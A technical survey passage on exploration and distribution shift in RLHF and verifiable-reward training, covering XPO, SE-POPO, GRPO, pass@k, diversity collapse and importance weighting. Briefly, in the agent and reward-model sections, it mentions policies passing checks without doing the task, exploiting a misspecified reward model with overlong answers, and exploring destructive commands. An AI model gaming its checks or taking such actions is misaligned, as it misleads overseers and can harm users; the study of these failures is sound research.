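A preference label compares two responses, so a learner exploring a response of uncertain quality must also choose another to compare it with. A poor choice can make the label almost uninformative.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards could be 0, 6 and 8. The reference policy nearly always produces the worst one. XPO uses the reference policy for one response in each pair, so it mostly compares the two good responses with the bad one. The response with reward 6 loses to the bad one about once in 400 comparisons, and the response with reward 8 about once in 3,000, so it takes hundreds of labels to detect any difference between them. If the two good responses were compared with each other, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a dozen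 labels would usually be enough to identify it.

Li and Yan prove that pairing with the reference policy can delay learning for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$ if good responses are rare enough under that policy. The result guarantees a loss of only 0.01, with a probability of only 1/64.

Drawing both responses from the current policy doesn't solve the problem if the bonus measures a different uncertainty from the one the labels reduce. Li and Yan show this for VPO, a method related to XPO whose bonus measures rewards relative to a fixed calibration policy. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, two others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. The calibration policy always produces the good response. If the first pair contains only poor responses, their rewards relative to the good one remain uncertain, so the bonus favours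 both. VPO then keeps comparing the poor responses with each other, which provides no information about the good one.

With probability at least 16%, it stays half a point below the optimum for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, which is about 11,000 when $R_{\max} = 1$ and β = 0.1. Coverage isn't the cause, since $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 3.

Li and Yan's method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures its exploration bonus relative to the current policy. The total loss then grows polynomially in every parameter. But they prove this for a bandit without prompts, and the bound includes the square of the number of possible responses, so it isn't directly useful for whole texts.

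In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the exponential scaling to the flat ends of the logistic curve. When the reward gap is large, a tiny error in the estimated win rate corresponds to a large error in the estimated reward. Such gaps are realistic, for instance when only one of two answers is correct. If the correct answer wins 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9 points, and the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in XPO's guarantee is about a million.

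SE-POPO changes both the bonus and the opponent that the policy is compared against. The bonus depends on the policy's predicted win rate, which can never exceed 1, instead of its predicted reward. The opponent starts as the reference policy and stays fixed for a period of training. The improved policy then becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats about $R_{\max}$ times. If the current policy wins three quarters of its comparisons, it is about 1.1 points ahead. Using it as the next opponent keeps later comparisons in the steep part of the curve, where labels are informative.

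When a response is at most one point better than its opponent, Chen and colleagues prove that its shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate. The factor $20R_{\max}$ replaces the exponential one. The number of labels is then proportional to $d\,R_{\max}^7/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall. XPO's bound contains $e^{4R_{\max}}$ because its shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. If $R_{\max}$ is 10, $R_{\max}^7$ is 10 million and $e^{4R_{\max}}$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$. The main theorem for SE-POPO assumes that win rates are linear in known features and that $\beta$ is very small.

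### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach a conclusion that appears to contradict all of this. Their learner uses no bonus. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, fits a reward function to all the labels, and adopts the policy that would be optimal if the fit were correct. They call this *greedy sampling* and prove that its regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, is

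$$O\left(e^{1/\beta}\; d\; \log(NT/\delta)\right)$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class, $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Standard bandit algorithms without a KL penalty can't in general do better than $\sqrt{T}$, which grows far faster than a logarithm. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences that no reward function fits.

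The reason is again the closed form for the optimal policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then whatever the rewards are, the optimal policy satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}$$

In an ordinary bandit, a greedy learner may permanently abandon a good action after a few unlucky results. A KL penalty prevents the learner from abandoning any response this way, so it keeps receiving labels on every response that might matter.

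The two conclusions differ because the analyses hold different quantities fixed. Wu and colleagues fix β and let $T$ grow, so $e^{1/\beta}$ is a constant. That constant is 2.7 when β = 1 but about 22,000 when β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the bound exceeds $T$ until about 280,000 rounds, even without its other factors. The lower bound for online DPO applies when the penalty is weak and the number of rounds is small compared with $e^{1/\beta}$. Wu and colleagues also assume that rewards never differ by more than one point, which rules out the lopsided comparisons that SE-POPO is designed for.

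Their simulations use β = 1 and six possible actions, so no response is more than 2.7 times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference policy. Greedy sampling did about as well as optimistic methods, with slightly higher total regret. These results are good evidence that a bonus adds little when coverage is good, but the simulations don't test cases where good responses are rare.

### Exploration bonuses in language models

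Before these methods, a common bonus in standard RL was based on counts: the less often a learner has tried an action, the larger its bonus. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, apply this idea to online DPO. Their method, COPO, increases the probability of responses in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y) + \lambda}}$$

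where $N(x,y)$ is the number of times the response appears in the data and λ is a small constant. With λ = 1, the bonus is 1 for a new response and 0.1 after 99 appearances. Bai and colleagues derive it from an uncertainty term of the kind that pessimistic methods subtract, which COPO adds instead.

Exact counts are useless for long texts because almost every response is new, so COPO estimates a *pseudo-count*, which is also high for responses that resemble earlier ones. It does this with a small network on top of the language model. Each time a response appears in the data, the program assigns it a random coin flip, recorded as +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict these flips. It can learn the single flip of a response seen once, but the flips of a response seen 100 times mostly cancel, and the square of their average is about 1/100. COPO can therefore estimate the count from the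 size of the network's prediction.

Bai and colleagues report better results than several online baselines on instruction-following and academic benchmarks, using Zephyr and Llama-3 models. Their theoretical bound still grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. In each of three training rounds, a preference model labelled a large batch of new pairs. The baseline was iterative DPO, which is the same procedure without the bonus. Chen and colleagues later compared both with SE-POPO in a similar three-round setup. The table gives the results after the last round.

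| Experiment and measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 27.3% | 29.4% | – |
| Xie and colleagues: Arena-Hard | 24.9% | 27.2% | – |
| Chen and colleagues: new prompts, judged by the training reward model | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Chen and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Chen and colleagues: MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

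XPO beat iterative DPO by about two points on AlpacaEval 2 in both experiments. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on their chat benchmarks can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so either result alone is weak evidence, but the agreement between two research groups makes a small real gain more likely. XPO also scored 76.0 on a test of school mathematics, compared with 72.9 for iterative DPO and 73.5 for the starting model.

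SE-POPO's largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge differed from the reward model that supplied the training labels. Chen and colleagues consider such benchmarks a poor test of the training method, because in practice the same people would provide the labels and judge the result. SE-POPO beat iterative DPO by only about one point when the training reward model was the judge. Its responses were also about 4% longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus, because it rewards lowering the probability of the opponent's responses and so encourages longer answers.

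They also tested, without any bonus, which policy should supply the second response in each training pair. Iterative DPO won 91.2% of comparisons with the starting model when both responses came from the latest policy, and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. This difference is consistent with their argument about lopsided comparisons, but it is within the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues observed.

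A simpler way to choose comparisons is to sample more responses and compare the best with the worst. Xie and colleagues used as a baseline an earlier model trained on pairs of the best and worst of eight responses, which required four times as many samples. It scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2, at 31.7%, but lower on Arena-Hard, at 23.1%.

These gains are much smaller than the exponential differences in the theorems. This may be partly because a fine-tuned model already writes reasonable answers to ordinary chat prompts, so its coverage is good and passive exploration works. The theory predicts large gains on prompts where good answers are very rare, and average scores on chat benchmarks are a poor measure of performance on such prompts.

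## Exploration when success can be checked

Running unit tests or comparing an answer with a known solution adds little compute beyond generating the response. Verifiable-reward training can therefore explore by sampling many responses to each problem and reinforcing those that pass. This works when the policy already succeeds occasionally, but if it almost never does, there is little to reinforce and extra checks don't help much.

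### From a group of rollouts to an update

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which compares the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ of $G$ responses to the same problem, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the notation of Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the advantage of each response is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

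The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group average replaces the value network that PPO trains.

If one response in 16 passes, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight pass, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. If 15 pass, each success gets only 0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced. Exploration is still passive, as in online DPO.

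A check is cheaper and more reliable than a preference label, but coarser. A rater comparing two failed proofs can prefer the one that nearly works, while a checker gives both 0.

### Groups without a success

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 512 with a success |
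|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | nearly all |
| 1% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 5% |

At a success rate of 0.01%, training goes through about 625 groups of 16, or 10,000 responses, for each success. The other groups have no effect. If every reward is 0, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage, and the gradient vanishes:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = 0$$

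*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups. It notes that they are most likely to occur on problems just beyond a model's reach, which are also the problems the model could learn the most from.

The zero comes from subtracting the group average. Without that subtraction, and with rewards of +1 and −1, training on a group of 16 failures would still make those responses less probable. The lost probability would move to other responses, but nothing would direct it towards correct ones.

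Success is rarer on tasks with many steps. If a policy gets each step right 80% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task in 1.2% of rollouts and a 40-step task in 0.013%. The share of 16-rollout groups with at least one success falls from 17% to 0.2%. Raising per-step accuracy to 90% would increase that share to 21% for the 40-step task, so a modest improvement from training on easier tasks can make it possible to train on a task where the policy almost never succeeded before.

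### New solutions or more frequent ones

Yue and colleagues asked whether this training finds solutions that the starting model couldn't produce, or only makes its existing ones more frequent. Their measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They draw $n \ge k$ responses to each problem, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

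$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four correct responses out of 1,024, for example, pass@128 is about 41%.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
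|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Success at the first attempt nearly tripled on new problems, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. The same pattern of higher success on the first attempt and lower success over many attempts appeared in other model families and in code and visual reasoning. Five other algorithms, including PPO, gave similar results to GRPO after 150 steps.

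Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the starting model solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest in a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of six on AIME. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

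They then measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the starting model and found that the starting model was already likely to generate them. This test covered only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

Standard RL has no such ceiling in Go or Atari games, where a policy that starts from random play can keep improving. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the enormous number of possible texts. Random text almost never solves a problem, so training has to start from a pretrained model, and it mostly samples responses that the pretrained model was already likely to produce. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did raise the whole pass@k curve, because those solutions came from outside the model being trained.

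### What a falling average can hide

A fall in pass@256 means that training lost more problems than it gained, though it may still have gained some. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Across the two, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary training is bound to produce this pattern. If a problem's success rate is one in eight, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the policy less varied, which harms performance elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. The share of problems with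 seven or eight successes grew from 16% to 64%. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also followed the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solved. Some of these changes are luck, since a problem with a 0.1% success rate fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. In a stronger test, they updated the policy only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the starting model's on both difficult benchmarks.

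*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the starting model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. The total number of solved problems can therefore stay nearly flat even as the model gains some and loses others.

Other results support the view that training mostly brings out existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The starting model solved each one within 64 attempts. But it already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts, so the result is weak evidence about hard problems. In the same experiments, a short RL run mainly taught the model to format its answers, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

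If RL only amplified the starting model's most likely responses, a different way of sampling from that model should produce the same gain. *Power sampling* raises each response's probability to a power and rescales, which makes likely responses more likely whether or not they are correct. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds that this doesn't consistently recover the gain from RL on AIME, but that replacing a few of the starting model's tokens with the trained model's choices gives a higher pass@256 than the trained model's. RL therefore adds useful decisions, and these don't have to come with a loss of variety.

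### Longer training, larger groups and outside help

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a method for prolonged training, as evidence that it can extend what a model can solve. But according to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL plateaus after about 3,000 steps. Continuing with 16 responses per problem raised the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08, after which it slipped to 62.02. Continuing with 512 responses per problem raised it to 62.85 in 134 steps. The gain is small, but an improvement is what we would expect when rewards are sparse, since larger groups contain more rare successes.

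Cai and colleagues instead supplied solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 responses per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They chose ten problems that it rarely solved and ten just beyond its reach, fine-tuned it on the teacher's worked solutions to these 20, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary verifiable-reward training. Of the 538 test problems that the starting models never solved in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

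This supports using RL after a small amount of teaching, rather than RL alone. The starting scores also look too low. One of the five models had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved only 15.2% of a standard mathematics set at the first attempt, which suggests that many of its correct answers were not counted. Part of the improvement may therefore be in how the models present their answers.

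### Combining known skills

The dispute depends partly on what counts as new. If a model writes a correct 20-step proof once in a million attempts, it can produce that proof in principle, but 256 attempts have only about a 0.03% chance of including it. If training then makes the model produce the proof routinely, one could say that training amplified an old solution or that it assembled a new one from old parts.

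Artificial tasks let researchers test whether a model can combine skills separately from whether it has learned each one. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trains models to apply three functions in a row, then tests them on chains of other lengths, from two to eight. RL outperformed supervised fine-tuning by an average of 40.3 percentage points on combinations the models had not seen, a much larger gap than on familiar ones. RL's results also depended on the training examples. Models trained with RL on three-function chains scored 42.6% on chains of four functions, while those trained with RL on single functions scored only 14.8%.

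*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that RL can teach a model to combine skills if fine-tuning has already taught it each skill separately, and that otherwise RL tends to amplify what the model already does. On the paper's hardest test, a model of about a billion parameters scored 36.9% when it was fine-tuned on the separate skills and then trained with RL, compared with 10.5% when it was fine-tuned directly on combined tasks.

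Results are much poorer when tasks require more than recombining known skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trains a model to write programs that simulate moving objects, rewarding only programs that pass every test. The success rate jumped around step 200, and the trained model solved 60–70% of tasks that combined known features in new ways. Its success rate stayed near zero on tasks with qualitatively different motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same limit in mathematics. RL raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points from 13%, but accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a different strategy. Even a strategy that works in training may not carry over to other tasks. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), models used the intended method on training tasks but fell back on a brittle one elsewhere.

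Studies of the models' internals also report different effects. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which outputs a model favours but not how it represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features linked to reasoning that were absent early in RL and present by the end. These results are compatible, since a model can acquire some features while its representation of errors stays the same.

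### Why the policy becomes less varied

*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It is zero when the policy always gives the same response and highest when all responses are equally likely. Entropy usually falls during verifiable-reward training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 16 responses from the starting model had an average of 15.6 different openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model.

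The cause is a feedback loop. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the policy uses A 10% of the time and B 1% of the time. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable score, the average policy-gradient step raises the score of response $y$ by an amount proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

where $J$ is the current success rate, here 0.11. A's score rises by 0.089 units and B's by 0.0089. Both methods are correct, but A gains ten times as much because the policy samples it ten times as often. If B becomes too rare to sample, training can't reinforce it at all, and B may be the method that solves some other problem.

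A KL penalty should in theory prevent this. In the closed form for the optimal policy, two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, so A and B would stay at ten to one. But many training recipes omit the penalty, and when Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. The penalty apparently doesn't always preserve variety during training, even though it does at the optimum.

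RLHF also reduces variety, but its objective directly causes part of the reduction. A checker gives two correct solutions the same reward, while a reward model almost always scores one above the other. When β is small, even a slight preference for one style makes it dominate, though the two answers may be equally useful. This makes a chat assistant's responses more alike. In mathematics, losing variety also lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

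To add randomness back, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's.

### Remedies during training

Chen and colleagues tested several ways to stop the narrowing. They began with W-RF, which gives successes less weight than failures. One variant stops after five passes, and another skips problems with at least six successes in eight attempts. Their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much a higher success rate would still add to pass@k:

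$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Since $p$ is unknown, BBG averages this quantity over the success rates that are plausible given the eight results. With $k = 256$, problems without a success receive 97% of the total weight. The experiments used $k = 16$, which spreads the weight more evenly. They also gave successes less weight than failures.

| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
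|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| W-RF, 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| W-RF, skipping mostly solved problems | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Stopping early recovers much of the loss. BBG keeps pass@256 at the starting model's level and retains most of the gain in pass@1, though GRPO had a higher pass@1 on OlympiadBench, at 39.6%. On AIME 2025, BBG raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. All these experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and a single training set.

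The best choice of training problems depends on the goal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* reports the highest average benchmark scores from training on problems of medium difficulty, where nearly every group contains both successes and failures. Chen and colleagues improved pass@256 by training on problems the policy had just failed.

### Exploration by agents

An agent can explore within a single rollout by reading files or running a program for information. In the *Lean4AgenticRL* system, the policy does this while planning, and Wang and colleagues keep its findings available during execution so that it doesn't need to look again. Training adds exploration across rollouts by reinforcing the courses of action that succeed.

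The second kind requires repetition, and GRPO's comparison is fair only if every rollout in a group starts from the same state. With software containers, the training program can make 16 identical copies of that state. On a live system, the first rollout may delete a file or place an order, so the other 15 start from a different state.

Mistakes in agentic tasks also have consequences. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem can be discarded, but an agent with a 1% chance of sending an unwanted email in each rollout would send about 160 of them over 1,000 groups of 16 rollouts. Agentic RL therefore takes place mostly in purpose-built environments, and the policy can't explore anything their builders left out. For example, a simulated shop without refunds gives it no practice in handling them. The policy can also find ways to pass the check without doing the task.

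Rewarding intermediate stages lets a policy learn from groups in which no rollout succeeds. Wang and colleagues use these rewards only when a group's pass rate is 0% or at least 75%, because the outcome alone then gives a weak or unstable signal. In a failed rollout, each step receives −1 for the outcome, plus 0.2 if it belongs to a stage the policy completed or minus 0.2 if it belongs to one the policy didn't. If half the steps in a group with no successes belong to completed stages, the rewards are −0.8 and −1.2. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1 and −1. These are as large as the advantages in a group where half the rollouts succeed, so the small weight of 0.2 doesn't make the update small. What the policy learns from these failed rollouts therefore depends entirely on the stage checks being right.

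Restarting from a saved state partway through a task shortens the search. If each of 20 steps succeeds 80% of the time, a policy that starts after step 15 has five steps left and completes them in 33% of rollouts. Almost every group of 16 rollouts then contains a success, and training can move the starting point earlier as the policy improves. Cai and colleagues describe earlier work, called reverse curriculum RL, that does this with written reasoning. For an agent, the method requires saved states from a successful rollout and an environment that can return to them.

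Exploration bonuses are harder to transfer to agents. The experiments with XPO, SE-POPO and COPO rewarded novelty in single responses to chat prompts, where an odd response does no harm. An agent with the same kind of bonus would also earn reward for commands it had rarely tried, including destructive ones.

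## Distribution shift under a fixed set of preference labels

The reward model becomes less reliable as RLHF changes what the policy writes. Its labels usually compare responses from the fine-tuned model that RLHF starts from, so at the first step of policy optimisation it scores responses like those it was trained on. Thousands of steps later, the policy writes differently, but the reward model has been trained on no new labels. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs change while the rule linking them to answers (here, the raters' taste) stays the same.

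### Why unlimited labels may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses may not be enough to overcome distribution shift if the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly.

Suppose raters prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. The starting policy writes answers of 100 or 200 words.

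| Length of answer | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 3 | 3 |
| 300 words | 4 | 6 |
| 400 words | 3 | 9 |
| 500 words | 0 | 12 |

With unlimited labels, the reward model fits the starting policy's answers perfectly, with a slope of 3 points per 100 words. The policy then learns to write 500-word answers, which score 12 points but are worth no more than the original 100-word answers. Comparisons of 400-word with 500-word answers would have produced a slope of −3 points per 100 words. Each slope is the best fit for its own set of answers. A reward model that could represent the curve would avoid this problem if the starting policy wrote answers of at least three different lengths.

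In general, let $L^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the reward model's average loss on pairs of responses from the policy π. Let θ° be the parameters that minimise this loss for the starting policy, and θ* the parameters that minimise it for the current policy. Then

$$L^{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \ge L^{\pi}(\theta^*)$$

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. More labels bring the fitted parameters closer to θ°, which are the wrong ones for the current policy. A large network can represent far more than a straight line, so the gap may be smaller in practice, but with a finite number of labels the network also has ordinary extrapolation errors.

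### Stale rollouts

Old data cause a milder problem in standard RL. A recorded rollout may come from a policy that no longer exists, but its reward was correct when the environment returned it. What has changed is how often the policy would take each action. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by counting each response in proportion to how much more likely it has become:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[f(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right]$$

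If the old policy produced a response 10% of the time and the new one produces it 30% of the time, each recorded copy counts three times. $f$ can be any quantity computed from a response, including its contribution to the policy gradient. The formula requires the old policy to give nonzero probability to every response the new one might produce.

Large training systems need such corrections because they often train on *stale rollouts*, which come from a slightly older version of the policy. Some machines generate responses while others update the policy, and many would sit idle if every update waited for the slowest rollout. A long agentic rollout may even begin under one version and end under another. PPO also makes its data slightly stale, because it usually performs several updates on each batch.

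PPO handles this one token at a time. If $\rho_t$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and $A_t$ is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" limits the ratio to the given range. With ε = 0.2, making a good token more than 20% likelier than when the old policy sampled it brings no further gain. The ratio corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the changed probability of reaching the text before it. PPO accepts this bias to avoid the very large weights that whole responses can have.

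In RLHF, importance weights can correct how often each stale response counts. They can't correct the reward model's score for it.

### The variance problem

The weight of a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If training makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the weight is

$$1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000$$

Weights average 1 over the old policy's responses, so one this large can occur at most about once in 17,000 samples. Most batches will contain no such response and will miss its contribution. If a batch of 1,000 contains one and the other weights are about 1, that response counts for 17 times as much as all the others together. The estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from any single batch may be far off.

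### Reweighting the preference labels

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weighting to the reward model itself. They refit it to the old labels, but give each pair of responses the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\;\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The probability of the prompt and the rater's chance of preferring $y_w$ are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The method needs no new responses or labels. In the example with answer lengths, suppose one labelled pair in 1,000 compares a 400-word answer with a 500-word one. Such pairs would hardly affect an ordinary fit, but they would determine the slope if the weights reflected a policy that now produces answers of those lengths.

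A pair's weight is the product of two ratios, one for each response, so if both responses have become 17,000 times more likely, the weight is about 300 million. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, apart from a term for the complexity of the reward model, the refitted model's excess loss is at most proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$, where $W$ is the largest weight and $N$ is the number of labelled pairs. If $W$ grows tenfold, keeping this part of the bound the same takes 100 times as many labels.

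They keep the weights usable in two ways. *Relative weighting* replaces $w$ with $w/(\alpha + (1-\alpha)w)$, which cannot exceed 10 when α = 0.9. *Flattening* raises the weight to a small power η, which is 0.001 in the language-model experiments. Flattening alone turns a weight of 300 million into 1.02, and a weight of one 300-millionth into 0.98. This solves the variance problem but removes almost all of the correction.

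Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so the method works in stages. In each stage, PPO trains the policy on 100,000 responses, and the method then refits the reward model with the new weights. After that, the KL penalty keeps the policy near its latest version instead of the original reference policy, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate there. The value network starts afresh at each stage.

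In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged the results. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset. Pythia and Qwen 2.5 are families of open language models.

| Model and task | Fine-tuned model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Corrected, 2 stages | Corrected, 3 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
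| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

After three stages, the method beat ordinary online RL by 9 to 28 points on summaries and by about 3 on chat. Only the first row averages several runs. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the method's win rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO.

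Most of the gain may come from moving the KL reference rather than from the importance weights. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%, so the moving reference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining four points are weak evidence that reweighting the labels helps, because they come from a single run, results in the main experiment varied by two or three points between runs, and the flattened weights are close to 1. A weaker KL penalty around the original reference also improved PPO, but by less than the full method.

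### What DPO needs from its data

DPO uses the same fixed labels but never samples from the policy it trains. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that it therefore needs better data coverage than online RL. Their *global coverage* condition limits the same ratio as the coverage coefficient, but for every policy instead of only the optimal one:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{global}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

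*Partial coverage* requires a similar limit, $C_{\text{partial}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. This limit can be much smaller because it ignores policies that move far away. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, the shortfalls are at most proportional to

$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\;\text{for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{partial}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\;\text{for online RLHF}$$

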